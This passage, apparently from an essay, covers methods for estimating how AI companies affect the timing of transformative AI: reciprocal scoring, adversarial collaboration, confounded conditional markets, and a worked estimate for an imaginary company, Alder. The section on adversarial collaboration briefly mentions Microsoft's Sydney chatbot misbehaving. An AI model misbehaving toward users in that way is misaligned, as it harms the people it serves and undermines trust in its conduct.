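| Prizes for matching the real outcomes | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on the first measure. On a second measure, which used people's whole ranges, it did slightly worse (−0.51 against −0.61), a difference that chance would produce only about 3% of the time. The experiment was also easier than the real problem because people were predicting the answers of superforecasters, who were themselves competing to match real outcomes. Two teams estimating ChatGPT's effect could only predict each other's estimates, with no observed outcome to check either against.

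The second study in *Reciprocal Scoring* used this harder design. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19 that year, with no new policy and with each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Each forecaster worked alone for four days before seeing their teammates' forecasts, which reduces anchoring. The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is an identical order.

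Although they agreed, they underestimated deaths. Their median forecast for 2020, assuming no new policy, was 280,000 deaths, but the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but that year's total had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The reported 2020 figure was near the 75th percentile of their forecasts, so they had considered it possible.

These forecasts illustrate critics' objection that reciprocal scoring rewards shared error. If one team's median was 280,000, a member of the other team who wrote 379,000 would have been almost exactly right and would have lost money. A forecaster who expects everyone else to guess too low does best by guessing too low as well. Karger and colleagues reply that people have no reason to expect bias from forecasters with strong records. But in their anonymous survey of participants, 7 of the 19 respondents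 admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. On average, those seven estimated the difference at about 15%.

Private information causes a similar problem. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

so it pays to use the fact. This works for an obscure article. It doesn't work for a secret. If each person has only a one in a thousand chance of learning that Google planned to launch a chatbot in January 2023, the whole team misses it 95% of the time, and the method pays an insider to ignore the best evidence available. The organiser would have to show such evidence to both teams first.

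Nobody can check the estimated effects of the 13 policies directly against later deaths, because the United States didn't introduce the policies as described. Later research on similar policies partly supports the ranking. Like the forecasters, it found that banning gatherings of more than 50 people and tracing contacts had relatively weak effects. But the forecasters rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. In their report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues advise treating scores of this kind "warily", and trusting them only if they reduce noise or bias or help to predict things that can be checked.

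### Let opponents choose the test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree decide together, before seeing the evidence, what would change their minds. This makes it harder for the losing side to explain the result away. Habryka's use of Microsoft's Sydney as a test of his view about RLHF did not meet this standard, because Sydney was already misbehaving and Christiano had never agreed that it would be a test.

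Two people who disagree about how much Anthropic drives the race could agree on a test involving its next major release. The one who thinks Anthropic drives the race might say there is a 70% chance that OpenAI will respond by bringing a launch forward by at least a month, while the one who thinks Anthropic hardly matters might say 20%. If OpenAI does, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, so an observer who gave each view 50% should raise the first view to 78%. If OpenAI doesn't, the observer should lower it to 27%. To check the result, the two people would need access to OpenAI's original schedule, which an outside evaluator could keep under seal.

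The test concerns a release shift, so both people could accept the result and still disagree about the pass-through. Whoever predicted wrongly can also blame some other assumption. Virmajoki points out that a prediction follows from a general rule only with extra assumptions, any of which might be at fault when the prediction fails. To limit this, the two people should write down in advance which excuses they would accept, such as a shortage of chips.

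In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. They spent weeks looking for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. Neither group moved much toward the other during the study, and participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. People may learn exactly why they disagree without agreeing any more.

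### Why conditional prediction markets can mislead

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 35 cents suggests a probability of about 35%. A conditional market cancels all trades if some condition isn't met. The effect of pausing AI development may not equal the difference in price between a market on transformative AI arriving by a certain date if companies pause and another on its arriving by then if they don't.

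The trouble is that companies don't pause at random. Suppose the world is equally likely to be fast, with AI advancing quickly, or slow. Companies are more likely to pause in a fast world because they are more frightened:

| | Fast world | Slow world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that companies pause | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of transformative AI by the date, without a pause | 60% | 10% | 35% |
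| Chance of transformative AI by the date, with a pause | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |

Pausing lowers the chance in both worlds, and on average it lowers it from 35% to 27.5%. But a trader who learns that companies have paused should conclude that the world is probably fast. With a pause, there is an 80% chance of a fast world, and without one there is a 20% chance. Well-informed traders would therefore set these prices:

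with a pause: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%

without a pause: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

The traders correctly estimated what people should expect after hearing about a pause, which is different from what a pause would cause. Someone who took the difference between their estimates as the effect of pausing would conclude that pausing doubles the chance of transformative AI by that date.

Karger and colleagues make the same point about masks. A forecaster who is sure that a mask mandate saves lives may still predict more deaths if there is one, because governments introduce mandates when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues therefore ask forecasters to assume that the government introduces the policy immediately, whatever the circumstances. That works with reciprocal scoring, which can score forecasts even if the policy never happens. A market can settle its contracts only on what happens,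 so traders would still have to think about why companies paused.

Randomising the decision would solve this. If companies let a public lottery decide whether they pause, half the pauses would happen in fast worlds and half in slow ones, and the prices would be 27.5% and 35%. But a company is unlikely to leave a decision worth billions of dollars to a lottery, and its shareholders might sue if it did. Companies could instead agree to let a lottery decide only one case in 20, with the market counting only that case. Traders would then get their money back 95% of the time, so they would have little reason to study the question.

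Companies can randomise smaller decisions more easily, such as which employees get a new model first. This would show how much the model helps employees with their work. Companies could also release a product in some countries before others, which would show how fast customers adopt it. Neither method would show the effect on the race between AI companies, because Google would react to a launch in Canada almost as fast as to one in the United States.

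### A founder who says the company "changed nothing"

Alder is an imaginary company whose founders left a larger AI company to start it in January 2021. Its chief executive is asked in late 2026 whether Alder sped up AI, and says that founding it "changed nothing".

The first step is to specify the question. Alder has customers and employees, so "nothing" can't mean no effect of any kind. Here it means no effect on the arrival date of transformative AI. In the alternative scenario, Alder's first investor fell ill and withdrew, and the founders stayed at their old employer. A crash in technology shares would also have stopped Alder, but it would have slowed its rivals too. The judgment uses everything known in late 2026.

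Nobody recorded an estimate in 2021, so the second step is to look for documents from the time. A court case has made public a rival's product plan from the month before Alder's first launch. The rival released a similar product five months earlier than the plan scheduled. It wrote the plan for its own use and had no reason to flatter or blame Alder. But it may have hurried for other reasons too, so Alder could account for anywhere from one to five of those months. The list of interests should include the chief executive's shares in Alder and upcoming testimony to legislators who want to restrict the company.

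The third step is to split the effect. Take three months as the middle estimate of the release shift and 25% as that of the pass-through, with a range of 5% to 50%. This gives a middle estimate of 23 days, a low one of about 2 days and a high one of 76 days. Alder had other effects as well. Rivals used techniques that it published. Its founders would have done useful work at their old employer if they had stayed, and Alder also campaigned for a safety law that slows everyone down. Here are rough guesses for each, in days by which transformative AI comes sooner:

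| Effect | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals released products earlier | 2 | 23 | 76 |
| Rivals used Alder's published techniques | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| The old employer lost the founders' work | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| The safety law slowed development | −30 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | | 18 | |

Adding up all the low figures gives a delay of 48 days, and adding up all the high ones gives an acceleration of 106 days. But it's unlikely that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, we can get a rough range by squaring each figure's distance from the middle, adding the squares and taking the square root:

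low end: 18 − √(21² + 15² + 10² + 20²) ≈ −16 days

high end: 18 + √(53² + 15² + 10² + 10²) ≈ 75 days

So Alder's chief executive could honestly say that founding the company probably brought transformative AI forward by a few weeks, but that the effect could be anything from a two-week delay to an eleven-week acceleration. If the executive says that the founding changed nothing, or a critic says that it brought transformative AI forward by two months, they are choosing one convenient value from that range and leaving out the rest.

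The range also shows that Alder and its critics should argue about the pass-through first. If they agreed that it was 25%, the high end would fall from 75 days to about 43. Agreeing on exactly how much the founders' work was worth to their old employer would hardly change the high end.
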